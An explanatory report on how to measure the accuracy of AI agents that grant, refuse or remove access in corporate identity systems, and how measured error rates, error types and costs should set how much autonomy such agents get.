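# Validating AI agents for identity and access decisions, and how much autonomy measured accuracy can justify

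## Identity decisions and degrees of autonomy

Identity and access management is the part of an organisation's security work that controls who may use its computer systems and what each user may do there. An account represents a person or program in a system. A credential, such as a password or passkey, lets the holder prove that the account is theirs. An access right lets the account perform a specific action, such as reading a customer file or releasing a payment. An identity decision is a decision to grant, refuse, keep, change or remove an account, credential or access right, or to change the rules that govern them. Until recently, people made these decisions, or they followed from fixed rules such as "everyone in sales gets the sales database".

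Software makers now also offer AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that gather information about a case and can act on it through other software. Some agents advise the person who decides, while others can carry out the decision themselves. Many organisations plan to start with advice and remove human approval as the agent's record improves. "Trusted-autonomy model" is a descriptive label for any scheme in which an agent may act with less human approval as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Time to Trust, from the research firm Gartner, is one example. The risks of such a scheme depend on the decisions it covers, most of which arise during an ordinary career.

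### From joining to leaving

Identity teams sort their work into joiners, movers and leavers. Suppose Ines joins a manufacturer as an accounts-payable clerk, paying suppliers' invoices. An entry in the personnel system automatically creates her account with the rights every employee gets, such as email. Those rights don't include the payment system, so she requests access to it.

A reviewer then has to decide, and ConductorOne, which sells access-management software, advises asking whether the user needs the access for her work and whether it suits her role. Several people may have to approve access to sensitive systems. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a third-party log of edits to the manuals for Microsoft's identity product Entra, preserves Microsoft's example of an employee who wants access to confidential customer data in a marketing application. She could need approval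 from her manager, from a department lead or the resource owner, and from a security risk officer.

The decision can go wrong in two ways. A wrong grant gives or keeps access that the organisation should have refused or removed, and a wrong refusal does the reverse. If Ines receives the right to change suppliers' bank details when she only needed to pay invoices, nothing visible happens that day, but she and anyone who steals her password can now use that right. If she receives no access, invoices go unpaid and suppliers complain within weeks. Salesforce's *Smarter Access Governance*, a vendor's essay, similarly illustrates both errors with invented examples of an analyst who waits hours for a compliance dashboard before an audit and a contractor who gets into sensitive financial data because the checks were lax.

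A month later, someone calls the help desk, says she is Ines and asks for a new password. The question now is whether the caller is Ines, since nobody doubts that Ines should have her account. Wrongly granting the request gives an impostor everything the account can reach, all at once. Wrongly refusing it locks the real Ines out of everything, perhaps for a day.

After two years Ines moves to purchasing, where she approves new suppliers. She gains the rights she needs for the new job and keeps her old ones unless someone removes them. Organisations look for such outdated rights in periodic access reviews, also known as certifications, in which a manager or the owner of a resource decides whether each person should keep each right. *In the agentic era, standing privilege must go* (Kerravala, 2026) describes this kind of governance as running on a calendar, with quarterly certifications and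 annual audits. If the reviewer wrongly lets Ines keep her old rights, she could both invent a supplier and pay it. If the reviewer removes a right she still uses, she would find out in the middle of a task.

Reviewers make these errors too. Microsoft concedes in its training material that they don't always have the records they need and often lack the time to finish. Simple rules prevent only some of these errors. One rule in Microsoft's manual for ordinary reviews, reproduced in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, is to approve access if the user has signed in within the last 30 days and deny it otherwise. This rule measures recent activity, but the reviewer has to judge whether the user needs the access. Ines signs in every morning, so she would keep her payment rights, while a colleague four months into parental leave would lose hers.

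Late one Saturday, Ines's account signs in from a country where she has never worked, and someone has to decide whether to disable it. If an intruder has signed in, leaving the account enabled is a wrong grant, and the intruder has the rest of the weekend to use it. If Ines is checking her email on holiday, disabling it is a wrong refusal. That is an annoyance for most accounts, but it also stops other people's work if the account belongs to the only administrator on call or to a program that runs the payroll. Someone has to make the same decision when Ines leaves the company. Leaving her account enabled then is a wrong grant, and nobody is left to notice odd behaviour in it.

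The last kind of decision, changing a sign-in policy, affects Ines only as one of thousands of people. The policy sets the conditions people must meet to sign in, such as supplying a second proof of identity besides the password. If it is mistakenly loosened for a group, every member of that group is wrongly granted access. Tightening it by mistake can lock out the whole company, including the administrators who would fix it, so organisations keep emergency "break glass" accounts that are exempt from such policies. Editing a policy requires privileged access, which lets its holder change systems, security settings or other people's access. Counting errors in granting privileged access understates their harm, because the holder can go on to grant more access.

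Programs hold access too. Kerravala reports that Mark McClain, chief executive of the identity-security company SailPoint, cited a study in which service accounts, programming keys and AI agents outnumbered human identities 109 to one. Ping Identity's *PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud* has people review what AI agents can reach and lets them set a time limit on it. Holding access and deciding about access are separate roles, but an agent that carries out its own decisions about other people's access must hold privileged access itself, so somebody has to review its account too.

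### How much the agent may do alone

Between advice and full independence lie several arrangements, and the Saturday-night sign-in shows how they differ.

1. Recommend: the agent advises disabling Ines's account, and a person who agrees disables it.
2. Act after approval: the agent prepares the step and carries it out once a person says yes.
3. Act unless vetoed: the agent announces that it will disable the account in, say, fifteen minutes, and does so if nobody objects.
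4. Act and report: the agent disables the account at once and tells a person, who can restore it.
5. Act without case-by-case review: the agent disables the account and nobody looks at the case, though people may later check totals or a sample.

The largest step on this scale is from the second degree to the third, because from the third onwards the agent goes ahead without an answer, whereas under the first two an unanswered message leaves things as they were. A veto window at three in the morning therefore offers little protection if the person who holds the veto is asleep.

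The harm from an unanswered approval request also depends on the decision. If the agent needs approval to grant access and no one responds, the applicant goes without, and the likely error is a wrong refusal. If it needs approval to disable a suspicious account, the account stays open, and the likely error is a wrong grant. Requiring human approval for every decision is therefore cautious for access requests but risky for suspicious accounts, because an intruder may keep access while the agent waits.

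Decisions differ just as much in how fully they can be reversed. Under the fourth degree, a person can re-enable a wrongly disabled account or withdraw a wrong grant in a minute, but withdrawing the grant doesn't recover anything the recipient has already copied. The formal degree may also overstate the human role. A reviewer with two hundred items and an hour to check them may approve everything the agent proposes, in which case the second degree works like the fifth in practice.

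Autonomy should therefore be set for each decision class, not for the agent as a whole. A decision class is a group of decisions similar enough in kind and consequence to share one error estimate and one level of autonomy. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 access requests and gets 100 wrong, which makes it 99% accurate. Of these requests, 9,500 were for routine things such as mailing lists, and the agent got 10 of them wrong, or about 0.1%. The other 500 were for privileged access, and it got 90 of those wrong, or 18%. The overall accuracy of 99% doesn't describe either class, and the two need different levels of autonomy.

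Salesforce recommends a similar approach, in which software evaluates each request against policy and risk, then approves it, refuses it or passes it to a manager or the asset's owner. Common, low-risk requests follow pre-approved models, people keep oversight of critical or sensitive ones, and grants expire automatically. A refused request leads to "no further action", so an applicant whom the software refuses in error has no next step. Automatic refusal is a separate class of decision with its own error rate, though a designer who worries mainly about wrong grants will find it natural for the process to end there.

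### What the products can do

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent, which looks for gaps in a customer's sign-in policies and suggests changes, shows how autonomy can be set separately for each action. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* (June 2026 version) says that by default the agent cannot create a policy, even in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done to each sign-in without enforcing it. An administrator can allow the agent to create report-only policies, but a person must still turn each one on. In a feature still in preview, customers who use the workflow software ServiceNow can have the agent file each suggestion as a change request and make the change automatically once someone approves it. The default allowed more autonomy in January, when the agent could create report-only policies unless an administrator changed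 the setting.

The same agent has more autonomy to roll back a new policy than to extend it. It can extend the policy to the workforce one batch of groups at a time, but Microsoft stresses that administrators control the groups and the pace. According to Microsoft's December 2025 description, if the share of successful sign-ins drops below 90%, the rollout stops and the policy returns to report-only mode. Stopping without waiting for a person is sensible here, since a delay would lock out more employees. But the trigger can only detect a policy that wrongly blocks people, because an intruder who is wrongly let in counts as a successful sign-in.

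For a while, Microsoft had an Access Review Agent. For each item in the reviews a customer had flagged for it, the agent recommended approving or denying access and gave a short justification. It then guided the reviewer through the list in a Microsoft Teams chat. At this first degree of autonomy, the agent could read the relevant records and save its recommendations, but the final decision was recorded under the reviewer's identity.

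According to Microsoft's documentation of March 2026, a fixed scoring procedure produced the recommendation, and the language model wrote the justification and conducted the conversation. The score depended on whether the user had signed in, whether the account was enabled, whether the user's employment had ended, whether they had changed jobs in the past 30 days, and how closely they resembled others with the same access. It also used earlier review decisions and, for some reviews, the history of requests and approvals. Because separate components produced the recommendation and the explanation, testers could not use the quality of the explanation to judge whether the recommendation was right. And because earlier decisions affected the score, a reviewer's old mistake could lead the system to recommend the same mistake again.

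The agent handled group memberships, application assignments and bundles of access rights. It did not handle Entra roles, which include the identity system's administrative roles, Azure cloud roles, or groups under Microsoft's special controls for privileged access. It could not process reviews with more than 35 decisions or multiple stages, and it supported only English. Microsoft also warned that the agent's recommendations could differ from those on its ordinary review screens, so two Microsoft tools could give conflicting recommendations about whether Ines should keep her payment rights.

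Those limits applied to a preview that Microsoft has since withdrawn. In a notice in the same documentation, Microsoft said it was reassessing the preview after customer feedback, would not make the agent generally available, and would end the preview on 27 March 2026. It also said it would bring what it had learned into the ordinary access review. Microsoft deleted the agent's manual on 1 April, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, but one of its overviews still listed the agent in June. In the notice, Microsoft neither reported how accurate the agent's recommendations were nor attributed the withdrawal to inaccuracy.

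Other Microsoft agents cover, or nearly cover, the remaining decisions in Ines's story. The Identity Risk Management Agent, in preview in June 2026, investigates up to 100 suspicious users in a run and proposes what to do about each. An administrator must approve every proposal. Microsoft does not support automatic remediation, and it cautions that the agent's output "might be incomplete or incorrect". Nobody can stop a run once it has begun, which is harmless while the run produces only advice but would be much less so if the agent could disable accounts. Another preview, for managing applications, gives its agent an identity that can create and disable applications. Outside Microsoft, ServiceNow's *Platform Approval assistance AI agent* gathers a person's pending approvals and supplies context, and the person approves or rejects them.

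SailPoint has gone further, at least in its announcements. In March 2026 it announced an agent that helps employees request access through a guided conversation (SailPoint, 2026). On 6 October, at its annual conference, it presented Autonomous Agents, which Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* describes as a fleet of specialised agents that monitor other AI agents, intercept threats and trim permissions. A companion product searches for dormant accounts, leavers whose access was only partly removed, access without an owner and hidden administrators. Customers choose how it responds, from a one-click fix, such as revoking access or disabling an identity, to fully automatic enforcement. These options range from the second degree of autonomy to the fourth or fifth. On 19 November, FinWave Japan's *SailPoint、自律型アイデンティティセキュリティとIdentityIQ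 9.0を発表* (2026) still described the automation from detection to repair as planned.

The company's case for autonomy rests on speed. Chandra Gnanasambandam, its chief technology officer, calls it "a fantasy" that an administrator could review and approve access for agents that make 10,000 tool calls (requests to other programs) a second. If each review took ten seconds, keeping up would require 100,000 people reviewing at once. People therefore cannot examine every call, but they could still decide in advance what the agents may access, or approve the rules that software then applies. Speed also matters little for the companion product's list, because an account that has been dormant for six months can wait a few days for a person to review it.

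Customers may be able to switch on automatic enforcement, but these sources don't show how often the automation is right. SailPoint claims that its agents can tell legitimate intent from malicious activity. Such a claim should come with error rates for the threats the agents miss and the legitimate work they interrupt, but the announcement gives neither. Salesforce's essay has no accuracy figures, and Microsoft's documentation for the Access Review Agent had none for its recommendations. The closest thing to a measurement is a Microsoft study, reported in ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features*, in which administrators using the Conditional Access agent completed key tasks 43% faster and 48% more accurately. That study measured how well people performed with the agent's help, while still making the decisions themselves.

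An organisation that wants to let an agent act alone must therefore ask, for each decision class, whether it can establish how accurate the agent is and, if so, how much autonomy that accuracy would justify. Knowing the accuracy does not settle the second question, because an error rate that nobody would mind in requests for mailing lists could be intolerable in edits to the policy that controls whether anyone can sign in.

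## What counts as a correct identity decision

Calling an agent 98% accurate means that 98% of its decisions matched the reference decisions, which are the answers testers score it against. If the reference decisions are poor, the percentage means little.

Testers can check some identity decisions against a fact. If a caller says she is Ines and asks for a new password, the company can afterwards ring Ines on a number it already holds and ask whether she made the request. It can also ask her whether a Saturday-night sign-in was hers. It is harder to decide whether an accounts-payable clerk should be able to change suppliers' bank details, because that depends on how her team divides its work, what else she can already do and how much risk the company will accept. Two competent reviewers may disagree. Most access requests and access reviews raise this harder sort of question. A tester can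 look for the answer in the written policy, past approvals, the reconsidered view of the person who decided, later outcomes or the judgement of independent experts, and the same agent can get a very different score depending on which the tester uses.

### Written policy

A written policy seems the natural reference, since it sets out who may do what. *LLMAC* (Zisad, 2026) used one to train and test Mistral 7B, a small language model, and reported that its access decisions were 98.5% accurate. The policy had seven rules for a system in which students submit, review and grade homework. One rule forbids grading a piece of work before it has two reviews. A program generated 10,000 artificial requests and used the rules to label each one allow or deny.

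The 98.5% therefore measures how faithfully the model reproduced seven rules. A program could compute the answer to every request in the test, so the score doesn't show how the model would handle requests that the rules don't settle, or whether the rules suit anyone's real work. Zisad compares the model with simpler rule-based methods that scored between 14.5% and 58.5%, but the program that labelled the requests would have scored 100%. An organisation with a policy this precise can run the program and doesn't need the agent.

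The score may mean even less than that. Zisad reports perfect accuracy on six of the seven actions and 92.1% on the other, replacing a piece of homework. Precision, the share of a model's answers of one kind that are right, was 99.1%. Recall, the share of cases deserving that answer that get it, was 94.8%. Suppose the test had 200 requests, of which 29 deserved "allow", and 26 of those were uploads, which anyone may make. If the model's only mistakes were refusing the other three, it would get all of these percentages, with precision and recall averaged over the two answers. A rule that allowed all uploads and refused everything else would make the same three mistakes and also score 98.5%. The published figures don't prove that the test looked like this, but any high score is worth comparing with that of such a crude rule before anyone trusts it.

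Most policies are written in prose, and turning prose into reference decisions introduces errors. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied five public access policies. Three language models and one of the researchers turned sentences of the form "only X may do Y" into rules for refusing requests. The researchers checked each rule against every request the policy could receive, up to 794,250 combinations. Sixteen of the researcher's 23 rules refused at least one request that the policy as a whole allows, as did 63 of the language models' 109 rules.

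The usual cause was a sentence that applied only within its own section. Suppose that, in the payments chapter of a company's handbook, only payments staff may open invoices, while in the audit chapter, auditors may open any financial record. A tester who checks the agent against the payments chapter alone will mark it wrong for showing an auditor an invoice. In 97% of the conflicts that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced, a rule other than the one behind the sentence granted the access. Enforcing the refusal rules without this check would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access the policies grant.

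Policy remains a good reference for clear violations. If the company forbids the same person from both creating and paying suppliers, an agent that lets Ines do both is wrong, whatever her manager thinks. But policy rarely settles whether she needs a particular access right for her work, which is what reviewers spend most of their time deciding.

### Past approvals

Every sizeable organisation has many human decisions on record, and it is easy to run an agent over them and count how often it agrees. Unfortunately, reviewers approve nearly everything. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study of a company in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the access they examined. Ten specialists surveyed for the paper estimated that, on average, 22.8% of the access in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive.

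The 1.2% comes from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021). Published figures for that case study differ. Elsewhere, reviewers are reported to have kept 93.9% of access, which would mean they removed about 6%. Both figures are far below the specialists' estimate of 22.8%, but that estimate is an opinion about organisations in general and was not measured at this company.

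Scoring an agent by its agreement with reviewers can rank an agent that does nothing above a perfect one. Suppose 228 of 1,000 access rights are excessive, and reviewers remove only 12, all of them excessive. An agent that keeps everything agrees with the reviewers on 988 rights, or 98.8%. An agent that removes exactly the 228 excessive rights agrees with them on the 12 removals and the 772 legitimate rights, or 78.4%, about 20 points lower. A company that increased an agent's autonomy once agreement passed 95% would give more autonomy to the agent that never removes anything.

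Measuring the share of access rights that reviewers remove is a simple way to spot those who approve without looking. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of five users with five rights each, where a review that removes two of the 25 rights has removed 8%. The article also suggests considering less frequent reviews if they change little. That is sensible if the access was already appropriate, but reviewers who approve without looking produce the same low percentage, and reviewing less often would then make things worse.

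An experiment with known answers gives firmer evidence than either the specialists' estimate or the removal rate. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 people, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to review 160 access rights in an invented marketing department. Half of the rights were excessive, and a one-page description of each team's work gave enough information to identify them. Participants kept 56.1% of the rights, and on average 21.6% of the access left after their review was excessive. Two participants gave the same answer to all 160 questions. Reviewers in a company probably lean further towards approval because, unlike the participants, they risk annoying colleagues by removing access, and they often have longer lists and vaguer descriptions.

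Testers can still use old records if they treat approvals and removals differently. An old removal deserves more trust than an old approval, because an inattentive reviewer leaves access in place, while removing it usually takes a reason. Testers can also find doubtful approvals by comparing reviewers with one another. Groll and colleagues did this with a method from crowd labelling, in which many workers sort data and nobody knows in advance who is careful. For each right that a reviewer had kept, they used models trained on other reviewers' decisions to predict what those reviewers would have done. In part of one company's data, the method flagged 33 suspicious approvals, and the company's specialists confirmed 30 as mistakes.

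Agreement with archived decisions is weakest as evidence that an agent is correct when the agent has learned from those decisions. Microsoft's withdrawn Access Review Agent used earlier review decisions in its recommendations, so some of its agreement with reviewers would have been automatic.

### The person's reconsidered view

If a recorded answer may be careless, a tester can present the case for the other answer to the person who gave it and ask again. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich and Huawei, is the most detailed test of this idea. It examined requests by apps to use a phone's camera, microphone, location, photos, contacts or calendar. The researchers recruited smartphone users in Britain and the United States and kept 307 after quality checks. Each participant wrote a privacy statement, a short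 description of what they were willing to share and when, and then decided on about 50 requests. This produced 14,682 decisions, excluding answers such as "not sure".

OpenAI's GPT-4o then decided the same requests, with each person's privacy statement in its instructions. It agreed with the individual's own decision 70.42% of the time, compared with 66.49% without the statement. Agreement ranged from 22% to 100% between people. In 10.43% of cases the model allowed a request the person had denied, and in 19.15% it denied one the person had allowed.

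At face value, the model was wrong about three times in ten. But each participant also reviewed up to eight of the model's decisions, along with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. In 611 of these cases, one had originally chosen to allow and the other to deny. Participants now preferred the model's answer in 48.61% of them, rejected it in 42.06% and were unsure about the rest. They were more likely to accept the model's answer when it was stricter than their own. Of those who had first chosen to allow, 59.82% accepted the model's decision to deny, compared with 27.27% of those who had first chosen to deny and accepted its decision to allow.

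About half of the apparent errors disappeared when participants reconsidered them, but it isn't clear how many should have. The participants had just read the model's argument for its answer and saw no equally fluent argument for the opposite one. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate correctness from persuasiveness. A follow-up study could measure part of the difference by giving some participants a well-written argument for a decision known to be wrong and counting how many accept it.

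As a further reference, the researchers fixed the expected answer in advance for 12 of their 111 tasks. Six were essential requests, which the agent was expected to allow, such as an app asking for the camera when the user wants to take a picture. The other six were sensitive requests, which it was expected to deny because the app had no apparent need for the access at that moment. The remaining tasks, which either came without a scenario or were a matter of taste, had no expected answer.

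They then calculated adjusted scores by taking the share of cases in which the person and the model agreed and adding the disagreements in which the feedback, or the expected answer, favoured the model. They had feedback on only some of the disagreements, so they assumed that the rest would have favoured the model at the same rate.

| Type of request | Agreement with first decision | Adjusted by feedback | Adjusted by expected answer |
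|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 70.98% | 86.90% | – |
| Matter of taste | 65.94% | 79.95% | – |
| Essential | 91.42% | 94.50% | 99.02% |
| Sensitive | 55.25% | 78.85% | 93.48% |

The adjusted scores run from about 79% to 99%. In the row for sensitive requests, the same model decisions have a success rate of 55%, 79% or 93%, depending on the reference used to score them. The 93% overstates the model's accuracy because it counts any agreement between person and model as a success, even when both allowed something they should have denied. When the researchers compared the model directly with the expected answers, it was right 86.51% of the time, and the seven-point difference comes from mistakes that the person and the model shared.

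Scoring against the majority can even reverse the ranking of two models. The majority of participants denied four of the six sensitive requests and allowed the other two. GPT-5, without any privacy statements, denied all six, so it agreed with the majority on four (67%). Grok 3 denied three but agreed with the majority on five (83%). Six requests are far too few to rank models, but the same effect penalises a perfect agent in a company whose reviewers keep all access.

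People weren't entirely consistent with themselves either. Some participants reported which permissions they had granted on their own phones. When they were asked about the same app and permission in the study, they chose "allow" in 77.33% of 472 cases. A model that predicted their real settings perfectly would therefore have missed some of their answers in the study.

Phone permissions differ from enterprise access in who has the right to decide. A phone's owner is deciding about her own data, so her considered preference can reasonably count as the correct answer. Ines doesn't own the payment system, so her opinion, even after reflection, can't settle whether she should have access to it. The tester would have to go back to Ines's manager or the system's owner, who may have their own reasons to say yes. Groschupp and colleagues also warn that training data that covers popular Android apps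 may not cover a company's internal systems. Newer models have also superseded GPT-4o, so its percentages don't describe today's agents. This applies both when it decided every case and when the researchers let it decide only the cases in which it was confident.

### Later outcomes

Looking at what happened after each access decision, instead of relying on opinions, can only partly show whether the decision was correct. If a reviewer grants Ines's request, the company may later find out that she misused the access or never needed it, but if the reviewer refuses, nobody learns whether granting it would have done any harm. This is the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Banks face it too, because they never find out whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid the loan.

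Suppose reviewers granted 900 of 1,000 past requests and refused 100, and nine of the grants led to trouble. A tester runs a new agent over the same requests, and it would grant 890 of the 900, including the nine bad ones, and 60 of the 100 that reviewers refused. The tester can look up the outcomes for the 890 and finds an error rate of about 1%. The other 60 have no recorded outcomes, and they are requests that reviewers had reason to refuse. If 20 of the 60 would have caused trouble, the agent's true total is 29 bad grants out of 950, or about 3%, but the records can't show whether the overall rate is 3% or 1%.

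Even the outcomes that do exist are weak evidence. An excessive right usually does no harm until somebody steals the account, which may take years or never happen, so the absence of an incident doesn't show that the grant was correct. Use of access is easier to observe, but it is a poor guide to need, as with Microsoft's 30-day sign-in rule. Wrong refusals can lead to repeated requests, complaints from managers or borrowed passwords. Counting overturned refusals gives only a minimum for the number of wrong ones, because some applicants give up.

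A company can deliberately create some of the missing outcomes. For low-risk access, it could grant a random tenth of the requests it would normally refuse, let the access expire after two weeks and see who used it and for what. Doing this with privileged access would be reckless. If requests are assigned to reviewers at random, the company can also compare reviewers. When one grants 95% of requests and another 80%, the outcomes of the lenient reviewer's extra grants give some idea of what the strict reviewer is turning away. Neither method covers a request that every reviewer would refuse.

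Outcomes are a better test of correctness for suspicious sign-ins than for access requests. If the agent disables Ines's account on Saturday night, the security team can't see what an intruder would have done next, but they can usually establish whether one had already got in by talking to her and examining the device. An organisation may therefore be able to measure the same agent's accuracy quite well for disabling accounts but only poorly for granting access.

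### The human baseline

Expert judgement can cover cases that have no recorded outcome, because an expert can assess a request whether or not anyone granted it. But experts make mistakes too. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes in full the trial of Microsoft's Conditional Access agent. The researchers recruited 162 identity administrators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and randomly chose about half to see the agent's suggestions. Everyone then worked on four tasks in a simulated company. Because Microsoft had built the company, the researchers knew what was wrong with its policies.

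| Task | Scoring | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find two policies to merge | Half a point for each correct policy | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Name the missing baseline policies | F1 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a gradual rollout | A language model's grade | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to a policy | One point for the right policy and at least half of the right users | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total out of 4 | | 1.80 | 2.66 |

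The baseline policies are a standard set of protections that every company should have, and administrators had to say which ones this company lacked. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, and it penalises both false alarms and omissions:

F1 = 2 × correct items named / (items named + items that should have been named)

Suppose seven policies are missing and an administrator names six. If only one of the six is right, F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, the average without the agent. If three are right, F1 is 6/13, or 0.46, the average with the agent. The agent's suggestions greatly improved the average, but it was still poor.

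Unaided administrators earned less than half the available points, although 129 of the 162 participants reported more than three years' experience in identity management. An earlier Microsoft trial by Bono and Xu (2024), *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, had a similar result. Participants scored 1.23 out of 3 on diagnosing sign-in problems without the AI assistant and 1.80 with it, though a third of them had no more than a year's experience in identity management. In both trials, the participants were freelancers examining an unfamiliar company. A company's own administrators know its history and would probably do better, but we can't assume they are right nearly all the time.

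Because the administrators still made the decisions, these scores don't show how accurate the agent would be alone. An average of 0.46 could come from an excellent agent that people often ignored or a mediocre one that they followed. Bono and colleagues say that Microsoft scores the agent's merge suggestions in live use by the same method it applied to the administrators, but they don't report the results. Full marks also don't always mean that the job was done properly. An administrator who found the right policy but added only half of the new users got full marks, even though the policy didn't protect the other half. Microsoft also ran the trial on its own product and set the same four tasks it had designed the agent to do.

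Results from live access decisions in companies would be more useful, but we found no 2026 field study that scores an agent's decisions against an independent reference. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati note that companies rarely publish their access policies and logs, which may be part of the reason. In May 2026 the trade publisher NHI Mgmt Group analysed an argument by the vendor Fabrix Security that agents can replace the habit of approving everything with decisions based on usage, colleagues' access and signs of risk, but the analysis contains no accuracy figures. NHI Mgmt Group recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent. This is worth doing, but overrides also become rarer when reviewers stop reading the agent's decisions.

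### Building a reference from expert judgement

Since one administrator's answer is unreliable, reference answers for access decisions need to come from at least two experts who judge the same cases separately. *WorkWorlds* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents in a constructed company, offers a model for the procedure. Two reviewers checked whether the material the agent could see contained enough evidence for each scoring criterion. An adjudicator settled their disagreements, and nobody reviewed their own work. The researchers fixed the criteria before the measured runs, so they couldn't adjust the answers afterwards to suit a model.

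For identity decisions, the tester would draw a random sample from a single decision class and include requests that the company refused. Both experts should see the same request, role, existing access and relevant policy that the agent saw, but not the agent's recommendation, the original reviewer's decision or each other's answers. Even a default setting can affect people's choices. When Baumer and colleagues preselected "reject" for every item, participants kept 51.8% of the access, compared with 57.8% when nothing was preselected, and their decisions were no more accurate. A recommendation with a persuasive explanation could easily have a larger effect.

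Each expert answers "grant", "refuse" or "not enough information" and gives a reason. At five minutes a case, the two experts need about 33 hours in total for 200 cases, a modest amount of work for a class of decisions that an agent may handle for years.

The tester should then measure how well the experts agree, and the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose both experts approve 180 of the 200 requests, both refuse six, and they split on 14, with each refusing seven that the other approves. They agree on 93% of the cases. But each of them approves 93.5% of all requests, so they would agree on 87.85% even if they scattered their refusals at random (0.935² + 0.065²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

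kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.93 − 0.8785) / (1 − 0.8785) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.42 indicates much weaker agreement than 93% suggests. Of the 20 requests that at least one expert refused, the experts agreed on only six. A tester who used their decisions as the reference could learn a good deal about how the agent handles routine approvals, but very little about whether it refuses the right requests.

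A third expert, who also hasn't seen the agent's answers, then reviews the 14 split cases and any that the others marked as lacking information. In *WorkWorlds*, six criteria went to the adjudicator because the reviewers disagreed and a seventh because both found the evidence insufficient, which led the researchers to repair a gap in the test. In a company, the gap may be an outdated job description, and once someone corrects it the experts can decide. Other cases will stay open because the policy doesn't cover them and the experts weigh the risk differently. Labeling these cases "grant" or "refuse" would make the agent's score depend on who the third expert was. They belong in a separate category, with no settled answer, until the system's owner makes a rule for them.

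Suppose six of the 200 cases have no settled answer, and the agent matches the reference in 186 of the other 194. The tester should report its 95.9% accuracy on settled cases alongside the number of open cases, because leaving those out would make the whole class look easier than it is. Accuracy across all 200 cases lies between 93%, if all six open cases count as errors, and 96%, if they all count as correct. The tester should also split the eight errors into wrong grants and wrong refusals, since the two rarely do equal harm, and record whether the agent passed the six open cases to a person or decided them anyway.

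## From error rates to a limit on autonomy

Suppose a company has reference decisions for 10,000 access requests in one decision class. The right answer was to grant 9,700 of them and refuse 300. The agent made 60 wrong grants and 40 wrong refusals. A confusion matrix, which compares an agent's answers with the right ones, looks like this:

| | Deserved a grant | Deserved a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
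| Agent granted | 9,660 | 60 | 9,720 |
| Agent refused | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The agent decided 9,900 of 10,000 requests correctly, so it is 99% accurate. Yet it granted 60 of the 300 improper requests, or one in five. A program that approved everything would be 97% accurate because improper requests are rare.

Precision and recall show the weakness if the tester calculates them for refusals. Precision is 240 / 280, or about 86%, because one refusal in seven blocked someone who should have had access. Recall is 240 / 300, or 80%, because the agent let the other 60 improper requests through. The same measures for grants are 99.4% and 99.6%, so a buyer should always ask whether a vendor's figures describe grants or refusals.

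### The same accuracy from different mistakes

An agent with 10 wrong grants and 90 wrong refusals would also be 99% accurate, and which of the two agents is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the phone-permission study by Groschupp and colleagues, Mistral Medium 3 worked from the same privacy statements as GPT-4o and agreed with participants only half a percentage point less often. Mistral allowed something the person had denied in 6.42% of cases, compared with 10.43% for GPT-4o, but was too strict in 23.65% of cases, compared with 19.15%. Mistral is the better choice if wrongly allowing a request does at least 13% more harm than wrongly denying one.

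Agents with similar accuracy may also need different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the researchers calculated what share of answers a clinician would have to review for the agent and clinician together to reach 76% accuracy. GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate alone and needed review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate and needed review of 29.6%. Review helps more when an agent's wrong answers are easy to pick out, which accuracy doesn't measure.

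A weighted average of several measures doesn't solve the problem either. Lonkar (2026) proves in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that any such average can rank one system above another that does better on the measure that matters most. For example, if five measures count equally, a system that scores 100% on four and zero on catching improper requests averages 80% and ranks above one that scores 70% on all five.

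### The break-even rule

To decide whether to keep human approval, the company has to compare its cost with the cost of the errors it prevents. Suppose the 10,000 requests lead to 60 wrong grants without approval and 20 when a person approves each decision. Each review takes five minutes and costs $6. Without approval, the company would spend $1 per request on monitoring the agent, for instance by checking a sample afterwards. Removing approval would save $5 per request, or $50,000, but add 40 wrong grants. The company would save money overall if a wrong grant costs less than $1,250 on average.

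The same reasoning gives a rule for any decision class. Let:

- a be the rate of wrong grants without human approval, and h the rate with it, both as a share of all requests
- L be the average loss from a wrong grant
- c be the cost of human review per request
- m be the cost of monitoring the agent per request

A request costs c + hL on average with approval and m + aL without it. Removing approval is cheaper when m + aL < c + hL, which rearranges to:

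L(a − h) < c − m

If c − m is $5, the company can tolerate one extra wrong grant in 100 requests when L is $500, but only one in a million when L is $5 million, even if the agent is equally skilled in both cases.

The rate a also depends on the requests people make. Here it is 0.6%, because 3% of requests are improper and the agent lets through 20% of those. If improper requests became twice as common, a would double without the agent getting any worse.

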